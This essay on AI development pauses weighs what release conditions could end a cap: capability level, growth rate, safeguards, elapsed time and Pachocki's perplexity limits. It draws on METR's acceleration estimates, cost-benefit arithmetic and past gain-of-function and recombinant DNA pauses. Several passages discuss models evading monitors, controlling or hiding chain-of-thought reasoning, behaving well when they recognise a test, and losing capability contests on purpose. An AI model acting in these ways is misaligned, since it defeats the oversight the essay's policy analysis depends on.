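Critics who find the proposal too weak object mainly to its speed. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, called the waiting periods "too fast". The progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as arguing that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". The example above supports his argument if each new model speeds up research a lot. If each model brings only small gains, the developer loses little by waiting, but the danger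 of a runaway loop is also smaller.

Amodei still rejects a full pause in AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. The critic behind the newsletter thezvi points out that the first reason applies only if some countries keep going, and would like Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The critic also doubts that a company that could no longer build AI safely would recognise this in time to stop. Anthropic's voluntary measures take effect when the company recognises that it can no longer build AI safely, and end when it is satisfied with its own progress.

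In September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The condition for lifting the pause is political, so Congress could end it by passing weak rules while the danger was high, or keep it for years by failing to agree on any.

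Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Companies could carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". This objection would apply to a waiting period of any length. If they are right about the tests, a 90-day wait would not reliably show how dangerous a model is. The argument is strongest for dangers that appear only when a model has more freedom than its testers allow. It is weaker for security flaws, which the OpenAI and Anthropic reviews found in large numbers when people looked for them.

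Other critics think Amodei's plan would give the government too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that it depends too heavily on the regulator, and that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it off. Le Pogam also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. The power to extend a waiting period is open to this criticism because an official could use it to favour one developer over another. Publishing the grounds for an extension and limiting the number of extensions would reduce the risk.

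President Trump has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress and let China catch up. Amodei proposes keeping the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would give US developers time to be careful. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. A 90-day wait for each new model would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if Chinese developers did not also wait. Chinese developers would gain less if American models kept improving during the wait.

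Competition may also explain why Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors and the race with other developers. That is an inference, but it fits Amodei's argument that voluntary commitments are fragile because one company that abandons them can put the public at risk. A legal wait would apply to every American developer, so none would fall behind its American competitors by waiting.

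Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the policy group LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. Bullock says the only federal bill the company has backed is the October draft, which would give the government much less power to restrict a model than Amodei's five principles would. If Congress passed only that draft, the 14-day wait would remain voluntary, so Anthropic could shorten or end it at any time.

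## What should a release rule measure if AI capability does not fall?

A release threshold below the trigger works only for a quantity that can fall. Share prices, infections and a platform's user numbers all do, but the capability of the best AI models has only risen. A regulator who capped a developer at one level of capability and waited for a lower level before lifting the cap would never lift it. The release has to depend on something else, such as how fast capability is growing, how good the safeguards are, either on their own or relative to the models, or how much time has passed.

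### Why a level of capability can't end a cap

Let C be the highest score that any of a developer's models has reached on a fixed test. C is the relevant measure because a developer that later trains a weaker model still has the stronger one. By definition, C can't fall.

Suppose a regulator imposes a cap when capability C reaches a threshold T and lifts it when C falls below T − b. If C never falls, the cap is never lifted, however small b is. Requiring C to stay below T − b for some time before lifting the cap doesn't help, because C never drops below that level.

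Because the true score can't fall, only a measurement error could end this cap. The measured score could drop if the testers change the test or draw out less of the model's ability than before. A developer that wants its cap lifted has a reason to encourage such errors, perhaps by giving the testers a version of the model that refuses some of the tasks. It could also delete its strongest model, but its staff would still know how to rebuild it.

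The regulator could instead raise T, as California raised its infection threshold after vaccinations. For example, it might raise the capability level that triggers a cap once software companies had fixed the kinds of flaws that a model at the old level could exploit. But the fixes would then be the real reason for the release, and it would be simpler to measure them directly.

A capability level can still serve as a trigger, though a noisy one. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers about eleven months of progress. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, or from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Under the proposal to halt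 development at a time horizon of two months, Sol would have been either far below the threshold or most of the way to it.

### The rate of growth

A growth rate can fall, so a rule can impose controls when the rate rises above one threshold and lift them when it falls below a lower one. A regulator would compare how fast a developer's models are improving with how fast they improved in an earlier period. METR made this comparison at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. News reports that AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's progress combine two of METR's estimates, one of the pace of progress and one of how much AI contributed to it.

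According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

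METR also considered why the pace had risen. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up from AI alone is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The same calculation at the two ends of the interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's own threshold is the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Eleven weeks of unusually good access were not enough to determine whether the company had reached that threshold.

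The estimate also depends on choices that a regulator would have to fix in advance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user found that METR's data also fitted quite well with a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Under the invented thresholds of 1.5 for reporting, 2 for audits and 3 for a computing cap, Anthropic might face no controls or be just short of the cap.

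Anthropic's reporting shows how a company may treat a measurement near its own threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and acknowledged that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that report. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

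Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying that explaining the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a regulator deciding whether to lift a cap would need to see it.

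A release would be harder to time than a trigger, because the regulator needs enough new data to show that growth has slowed. Suppose the scores lie around a straight line with a random error of standard deviation σ. With n evenly spaced readings over a period of length L, the standard error of the slope is about

σ √(12 / (n L²))

New models arrive at a roughly constant rate, so n is proportional to L, and the error is inversely proportional to L^(3/2). A slope fitted to three months of scores has 4^(3/2) = 8 times the error of one fitted to a year. METR had about a year of scores since the change of pace, and its interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A regulator that based release on a growth rate would have to either wait a long time or accept many false releases.

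Other indicators of automated research disagree by much more than sampling error. Anthropic's index of the share of its research that AI leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. On average, it doubled at least every five or six weeks, so a regulator who checked it quarterly might see it jump past any band between the two thresholds. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the company's measured pace had not quite doubled. By contrast, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted.

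Staff surveys are the weakest of these. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that an employee survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at judging their own speed-up. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A developer can make growth look slower by holding a finished model back from testing. The growth estimate for Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the company's unreleased models, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the regulator limits the computing power spent on capability research, the developer can call that research something else. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful work as capability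 work, because wrongly including harmless projects does less damage than wrongly exempting dangerous ones.

Even a growth rate that is measured exactly and reported honestly can fall for reasons that don't justify lifting controls. An effective cap will lower it, as it lowered the hypothetical automation index. A plateau will also lower it, even though the models remain as capable as before. Mehta's index has this weakness.

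### The state of the safeguards

Safeguards can improve while capability rises, so a cap that waits for them can end. The regulator would have testers attack the safeguards, for example by trying to get a model past the program that monitors it, and count how often they succeed. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below p, where

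(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If each attack had a 1% chance of success, 299 independent attacks would all fail only about 5% of the time. About 300 failed attacks in a row would therefore be a reasonable pass mark for safeguards that should stop at least 99% of attacks.

The calculation assumes that the test attacks resemble those that will happen later. A developer that learns which 300 attacks the testers use can block those and leave others open, so the testers need new attacks each time and shouldn't work for the developer. In June the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was the outside tester for Anthropic's new classifier.

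The model itself may also behave better during a test. Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour, in which lower is better, fell as its models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shared the data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to a Chinese report on the essay, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan cautioned that the larger models are also better at recognising a test. The improvement might be real, or the models might have learned to behave well when they recognise a test.

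A fixed standard also goes out of date. Many developers monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes down before it answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes two abilities that can make this fail, reasoning without writing the steps down and controlling what gets written. OpenAI found that better pretraining improved the first ability, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve the second. It expects models to become harder to monitor as they improve, though it calls its measures of both abilities imperfect. Kaplan has acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its chain of thought better than earlier models could. A regulator who lifted a cap because the monitors worked on one model could therefore be wrong about the next, even if the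 monitors had not changed.

### Safeguards compared with capability

The regulator can avoid this by repeating the test with each new model. The release variable is then the margin between the safeguards and the strongest model they have to contain, which can grow or shrink. Anton Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) similarly describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience and slowing down when they aren't.

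A simplified case shows what such a rule would achieve. Suppose we could put capability and safeguards on one scale. Capability grows by u points a year without a cap and by v points under one, while safeguards improve by s points a year throughout, and s lies between v and u. The regulator imposes the cap when capability draws level with the safeguards and lifts it when capability has fallen b points behind. Then

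time under the cap = b / (s − v)

time without it = b / (u − s)

Suppose capability grows 10 points a year without the control (u) and 2 under the cap (v), safeguards improve by 5 points a year (s), and the band between the two thresholds is 2 points wide (b). The cap then lasts 8 months and the free period 4.8 months. The control still switches on and off, and a wider band only makes each period longer. Over a full cycle of 12.8 months, the gap between capability and safeguards returns to where it started, because both have gained 5.3 points. In the long run, capability therefore grows as fast as the safeguards improve, however wide the band is.

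Repeatedly imposing and lifting a cap does less harm when the release rule measures the margin between safeguards and capability than when it measures a growth rate. The growth rate goes back up as soon as the cap ends, but any better monitors that safety researchers built during the cap are still there. If safeguards improve more slowly than capability even under the cap, though, the margin never recovers and the cap never ends.

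No common scale exists for AI capability and safeguards, so in practice the regulator would have to test one against the other. The developer's newest model, with its ordinary restraints removed, would try to get past the safeguards, and the regulator would count how often it succeeded. Kaplan wants direct tests of whether models can evade their monitors. Kaplan also believes that developers can keep track of specific misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test, if they strengthen the monitoring model as the monitored model grows.

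The contest is a weak test if the attacking model performs poorly. A developer could leave out its strongest model or train it in a way that makes it bad at this task, and a model that recognised the contest might lose on purpose. An evaluator with access to all of the developer's models could detect that the strongest one was left out, but nobody can reliably detect a model losing on purpose.

### Elapsed time

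A waiting period needs no testers, and a developer can't fake the passage of time, but it can choose when the wait begins. Anthropic's wait begins when the company finishes training a model, so a developer under a similar law could declare a model finished and keep improving it during the wait. It could also present a much stronger system as an update to one whose wait had already ended. A law would therefore have to define how much change makes a new model, which brings back the difficulty of measuring capability.

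### Pachocki's limits

In the most detailed recent proposal, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for developers to agree on limits set by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

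L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^L

L is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this on data from its internal codebase that it keeps out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The middle column below converts each loss into the probability that a model typically assigns to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

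| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could make good use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
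| 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that new abilities emerge mainly from progress on this one number, the loss, and that nobody could tell in advance which ability would appear at which level. The case for a limit depends on that uncertainty. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and investment in computing power and only partly because of automation. Pachocki thinks AI could set off an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that AI's help with monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

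The proposed rule uses different measurements to impose and lift controls. A developer stops when its models reach agreed levels of perplexity and other measurements. It may continue once people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would then agree on a second limit at a lower perplexity, with its own milestone.

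This rule avoids the problem of capability that doesn't fall, because it doesn't require perplexity to go back up. Noise in the perplexity reading can't make the limit switch on and off repeatedly, since the reading isn't used for the release. OpenAI's research also gives a reason to connect the two variables. Lower perplexity goes with more reasoning that a model doesn't write down, so the perplexity reading that triggers the limit also indicates that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting weaker.

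PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no initial limit and no date. The milestone has no pass mark, so for now the developers themselves decide when to lift the limit.

### Objections to a perplexity limit

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that developers divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln p over the passage is 100 for both. A developer that splits the passage into 125 tokens gets a loss of 100/125 = 0.80, while one that splits it into 147 gets 0.68 and appears to have reached the far end of Pachocki's window.

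OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. Dividing the total by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens would do it, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested reporting scores that way. A direct comparison is also possible. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's tokens, and published a figure of 0.819, according to the newsletter thezvi. Manheim still objects that a company proposing a common rule in good faith would not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

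The more serious objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining, while reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
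| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki, who lists among the metric's weaknesses that capability can rise without a matching fall in loss. The proposal's "other measurements" would have to capture such gains.

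Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining alone to push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Flawed reward schemes can teach a model to maximize its score by any means, so the restriction could move effort into a riskier method. Once a measure becomes a limit, developers also have reason to game it. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while hardly affecting its useful abilities. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, but agrees that a developer could do it by deliberately worsening a model's predictions on the test data.

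Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. As models approach that floor, an equal drop in loss removes a larger share of the avoidable loss, which is the part above the floor. If the floor is 0.5, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.65, the same step removes 55%. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger gains in ability between one milestone and the next.

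Stein-Perlman has two further objections to any limit on finished models. First, researchers can keep finding better methods while the limit holds, and nothing in the rule stops AI agents from doing that research, so the developer may have a store of improvements to use at once when the limit ends. Stein-Perlman would cap computing power or delay deployment instead. Second, Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If so, a strict release condition would keep the limit in place for years, and the companies would be under pressure to accept a weak one.

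### Other proposals with a condition for lifting

Amodei includes a similar rule among the five principles, under which developers could not exceed set capability levels unless safety had kept up. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter, goes further and calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

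| Proposal | What begins the restriction | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | An agreed perplexity, with other measurements | A milestone in monitoring |
| Amodei's fifth principle | A set level of capability | Safety that has kept up |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No measurement; the ban would apply at once | Scientific consensus and public support |

None of these release conditions requires capability to fall. Amodei's condition compares safeguards with capability, so it can stop being met when a stronger model arrives. Pachocki's milestone stays met once it is reached, so if a monitor later stopped working, only the next limit would catch the failure.

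The Statement's conditions, scientific consensus and public support, depend on opinion. An organisation could survey scientists and the public, but the results would depend on who counts as a relevant scientist and how the questions are worded. Companies and campaigners could also spend money to influence the results. Scientists would presumably want evidence about safeguards before they agreed, so consensus might depend on the same tests as the other two proposals and come later. Public support would also provide consent to the remaining risk, which the tests can't provide.

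Kaplan would rather combine several measures than rely on one threshold. These include capability benchmarks run after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a new model may help build its successor. The list covers most of the possible release variables but leaves open which would take precedence if they conflicted.

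### Five rules in four invented histories

Suppose a regulator caps a developer's computing power in month 0, when the developer is progressing at 3 times its normal pace and a capability index stands at 100. The regulator reviews the cap monthly under one of these rules.

- **Level:** lift the cap when the capability index is below 90.
- **Growth:** lift it when progress is below twice the normal pace.
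- **Safeguards:** lift it when the model from month 0 fails in 300 attempts to get past the current safeguards.
- **Relative:** lift it when the developer's newest model fails in 300 attempts.
- **Time:** lift it after three months.

In the first history, the true pace stays at 3 with or without the cap, but each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the second, the readings are exact and the cap works, so the pace drops to 1.5 and would return to 3 without the cap. In the third, the pace stays at 3 until month 6, when progress stops for good. The safeguards don't change in these three histories, and the models get past them in 5% of attempts. In the fourth, the pace stays at 3 while the safeguards improve. By month 8 they stop the month-0 model, and by month 14 they stop the newest model.

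The table shows when the regulator would first lift the cap.

| Rule | Noise around the trigger | Cap lowers its own reading | Plateau | Safeguards catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Growth | After 44 months on average, by mistake | Month 1, and the pace then returns to 3 | Month 6 | Never |
| Safeguards | Never | Never | Never | Month 8 |
| Relative | Never | Never | Never | Month 14 |
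| Time | Month 3 | Month 3 | Month 3 | Month 3 |

In the fourth history, months 3 and 8 are false releases, because the newest model can get past the safeguards until month 14. The plateau is harder to judge because the answer depends on why the regulator imposed the cap. If the purpose was to prevent runaway growth, lifting the cap in month 6 is reasonable. If the danger lies in what the existing models can do, the plateau does not reduce it, and the cap should stay until somebody builds better safeguards.

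## What does a restriction cost once its reason has gone?

A regulator can't see the day on which a danger ends, so any rule that avoids lifting controls too early will sometimes lift them too late. Each month of delay holds up useful research and does other harm. But a danger that testers had missed may also come to light during that month, so the regulator has to weigh that possibility against the harm of waiting.

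### The test for one more month

Let c be the cost of the restriction each month, H the harm that a false release would do, and Δp the amount by which another month would lower the chance of a false release. Waiting costs c and avoids harm worth Δp × H on average, so the regulator should keep the restriction only if

Δp > c / H

If c is 1 and H is 100, an extra month of testing is worth the delay only if it lowers the chance by more than one percentage point. A drop from 6% to 4% justifies the month, but a drop from 4% to 3.5% does not, even though 3.5% may still be uncomfortably high.

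People who disagree only about H can get different answers. The table shows how many months the regulator should wait if c is 1, the chance of a false release starts at 10%, and work on safeguards cuts that chance by a fixed percentage each month.

| Harm of a false release | Work removes 5% of the chance a month | 20% a month | 50% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 14 | 6 |
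| 10,000 | 77 | 24 | 9 |

If work on safeguards removes 20% of the remaining risk each month, an official who thinks the harm is ten times as large as a colleague does will wait about ten months longer to lift the restriction. If it removes 50%, the difference is about three months. Faster work on safeguards therefore brings the two closer on when to lift the restriction, even if neither changes their estimate of the harm.

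The test goes wrong if progress comes all at once. Suppose a new monitoring system takes six months to build and cuts the chance from 10% to 2% once it is ready. The chance doesn't fall during the first five months, so a regulator using the test would lift the restriction immediately. Yet keeping the restriction for all six months loses 6 units of value and avoids 8 units of harm, so the regulator should compare the total loss from the whole wait with its total benefit.

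The test also compares lifting now only with lifting next month. If the chance of a false release is 50% and no work can reduce it, waiting achieves nothing, so release passes the test. The regulator must therefore first check that lifting is better than keeping the restriction. If H is 100, the expected harm from lifting is 50, less than the loss from keeping the restriction for another five years (60). If H is 1,000, the expected harm is 500, and the restriction should stay.

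### Counting the cost in lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has applied this trade-off to the largest possible release, the launch of an AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the cost of waiting in ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If a successful launch led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the figure would be about 1,400 years. Launching now then raises life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

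(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If the launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

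If safety work removes 20% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.223 and the launch should happen when the risk falls to 9.8%. The table applies the formula to several starting risks.

| Risk at the start | Work removes 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 0.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |

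A month's delay leads to the deaths of about 0.2% of the people now alive. Counted in lives, it therefore passes the one-more-month test only if it lowers the chance that everyone is killed by roughly 0.2 percentage points or more.

Much depends on whose lives count. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, but mentions his 2003 paper, in which very long delays could be right if future generations count too. If losing those generations were ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, a month's delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of extinction by only about 0.02 percentage points.

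Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected mainly to this choice. The mathematician Olle Häggström (*Full speed ahead*) calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. One participant in an online exchange argued that society obviously should not base decisions on such an assumption. Bostrom replied that governments usually decide on an even narrower basis, since they care little about foreigners, let alone people born thousands of years from now. In another discussion, he accepted that he would not endorse the stance all things considered. An earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

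A cap on automated AI research would delay these benefits by much less than its length. If a month-long cap cuts a developer's pace from three times normal to twice normal, the developer loses a third of the month's progress, or ten days' worth at the faster pace. Deaths also would not stop the day a capable AI arrived, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials. The figure of 170,000 deaths a day is therefore an upper limit on the harm from the cap, and probably far above the actual harm.

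The other side of the test is just as uncertain, because testers may not know how much a month has lowered the risk. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. In Bostrom's model of a pass-or-fail safety test, a system with a 10% chance of catastrophe passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20% chance passes eight times in ten. If a system is equally likely to be either kind, it would have to pass 26 times in a row before it was 20 times as likely to be the safer kind.

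### What the 2026 pauses cost

OpenAI and Anthropic have described the costs of their 2026 restrictions, but neither has given a total in money or lost months of progress. According to OpenAI, meeting its new security standards in August caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many tasks involving its Astra model were still on hold eleven days after the company tightened that model's rules.

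OpenAI says its monitoring systems use about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. A developer with a fixed supply of computers would have to cut the monitored work by a sixth to make room for the monitoring. A halt stops all of that work, so replacing a halt with monitoring would let five sixths of it resume.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a broader effort that began in April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and stopped developing most new features. It also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks its models practise on, for about a month. During the freeze, staff found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated the faulty ones only after repairing them. This is a rare published figure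 for what a month of restriction achieved, but Anthropic does not estimate how much the repairs lowered the risk.

Both companies have reasons to make these costs look large or small. A large cost makes a company look responsible and strengthens its case for rules that also bind its rivals, while a small one reassures investors, which may matter to Anthropic because Common Dreams mentions that it was approaching a stock-market listing in November.

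Restrictions can also delay safety research, which uses the same models and computers as capability research. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority for its more secure environments, so the restrictions had evidently held up some of that work. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest in the weeks and months after they first get to study the finished system. A restriction that kept them away from the newest model would waste that period, which is a good reason to exempt safety work, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does.

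A restricted developer can also lose its lead. Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but this is again the company's own account. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, and that Chinese developers are doubtful to push the frontier much further if they caught up. If so, a month's delay would do less harm than Amodei's argument implies.

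The burden of a restriction changes the longer it lasts. Bostrom points out that a leading developer's voluntary pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. As the lead shrinks, another month of pausing hurts the developer more and protects the public less, because the competitor will soon create the same danger. A restriction that covers every developer avoids this problem.

There is little evidence that lifting a restriction late weakens compliance with the next one. Bostrom expects that people who think a pause came too early, and so was pointless, will be less willing to accept a later one. Network operators switched off route flap damping after it suppressed sound routes, and the American public lost confidence in the colour-coded terrorism scale. But both cases involve a control already in place, so neither shows how people would respond to a new one.

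Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. Staff might have seen too many earlier false alarms, or they might have been overloaded, since warnings had begun to arrive faster than people could deal with them.

### Two earlier limits on research

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which changes viruses to learn what makes them more dangerous. It lifted the pause 38 months later. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier for mammals to catch through the air, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

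The US freeze on funding gain-of-function studies followed safety failures at federal laboratories, and officials had meant it to be temporary, according to Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies*. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that it stopped 21 publicly funded projects.

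The pause could end without a fall in any measured danger. Officials assessed the risks and benefits, published policy guidance in January 2017, and took another eleven months to turn it into a framework for reviewing proposals. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) describes the framework as a condition for lifting the ban. NIH lifted the pause the day the framework appeared. From then on, a panel of experts had to assess the safety, benefits and ethics of each proposal involving an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

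The experiments were as risky in December 2017 as in October 2014. The final eleven months look most like a delay in lifting the restriction, because officials had already settled the main policy. They could have shortened that period by drafting the review procedure during the risk assessment, or by reviewing urgent projects under temporary rules.

CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the framework's release, but some still wanted to know how scientists should publish the results responsibly. In May 2025 a presidential order again paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

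The limits on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, ended more gradually. In July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to its estimated risk. In June 1976 NIH published guidelines for the research it funded, which banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories like those used for the deadliest viruses.

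NIH then relaxed the guidelines one group of experiments at a time. Revisions that took effect in 1979 exempted several types of experiment. Over the next two years NIH moved most work with a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* to the lowest level and then exempted most of it. In 1982 it replaced the outright bans with case-by-case review. Some of the evidence came from experiments designed to test the danger. In one, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus.

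The early rules still hindered research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted bacteria to make human insulin had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England. The company Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover, and succeeded first. Within a few years, NIH allowed much of this kind of work in ordinary laboratories.

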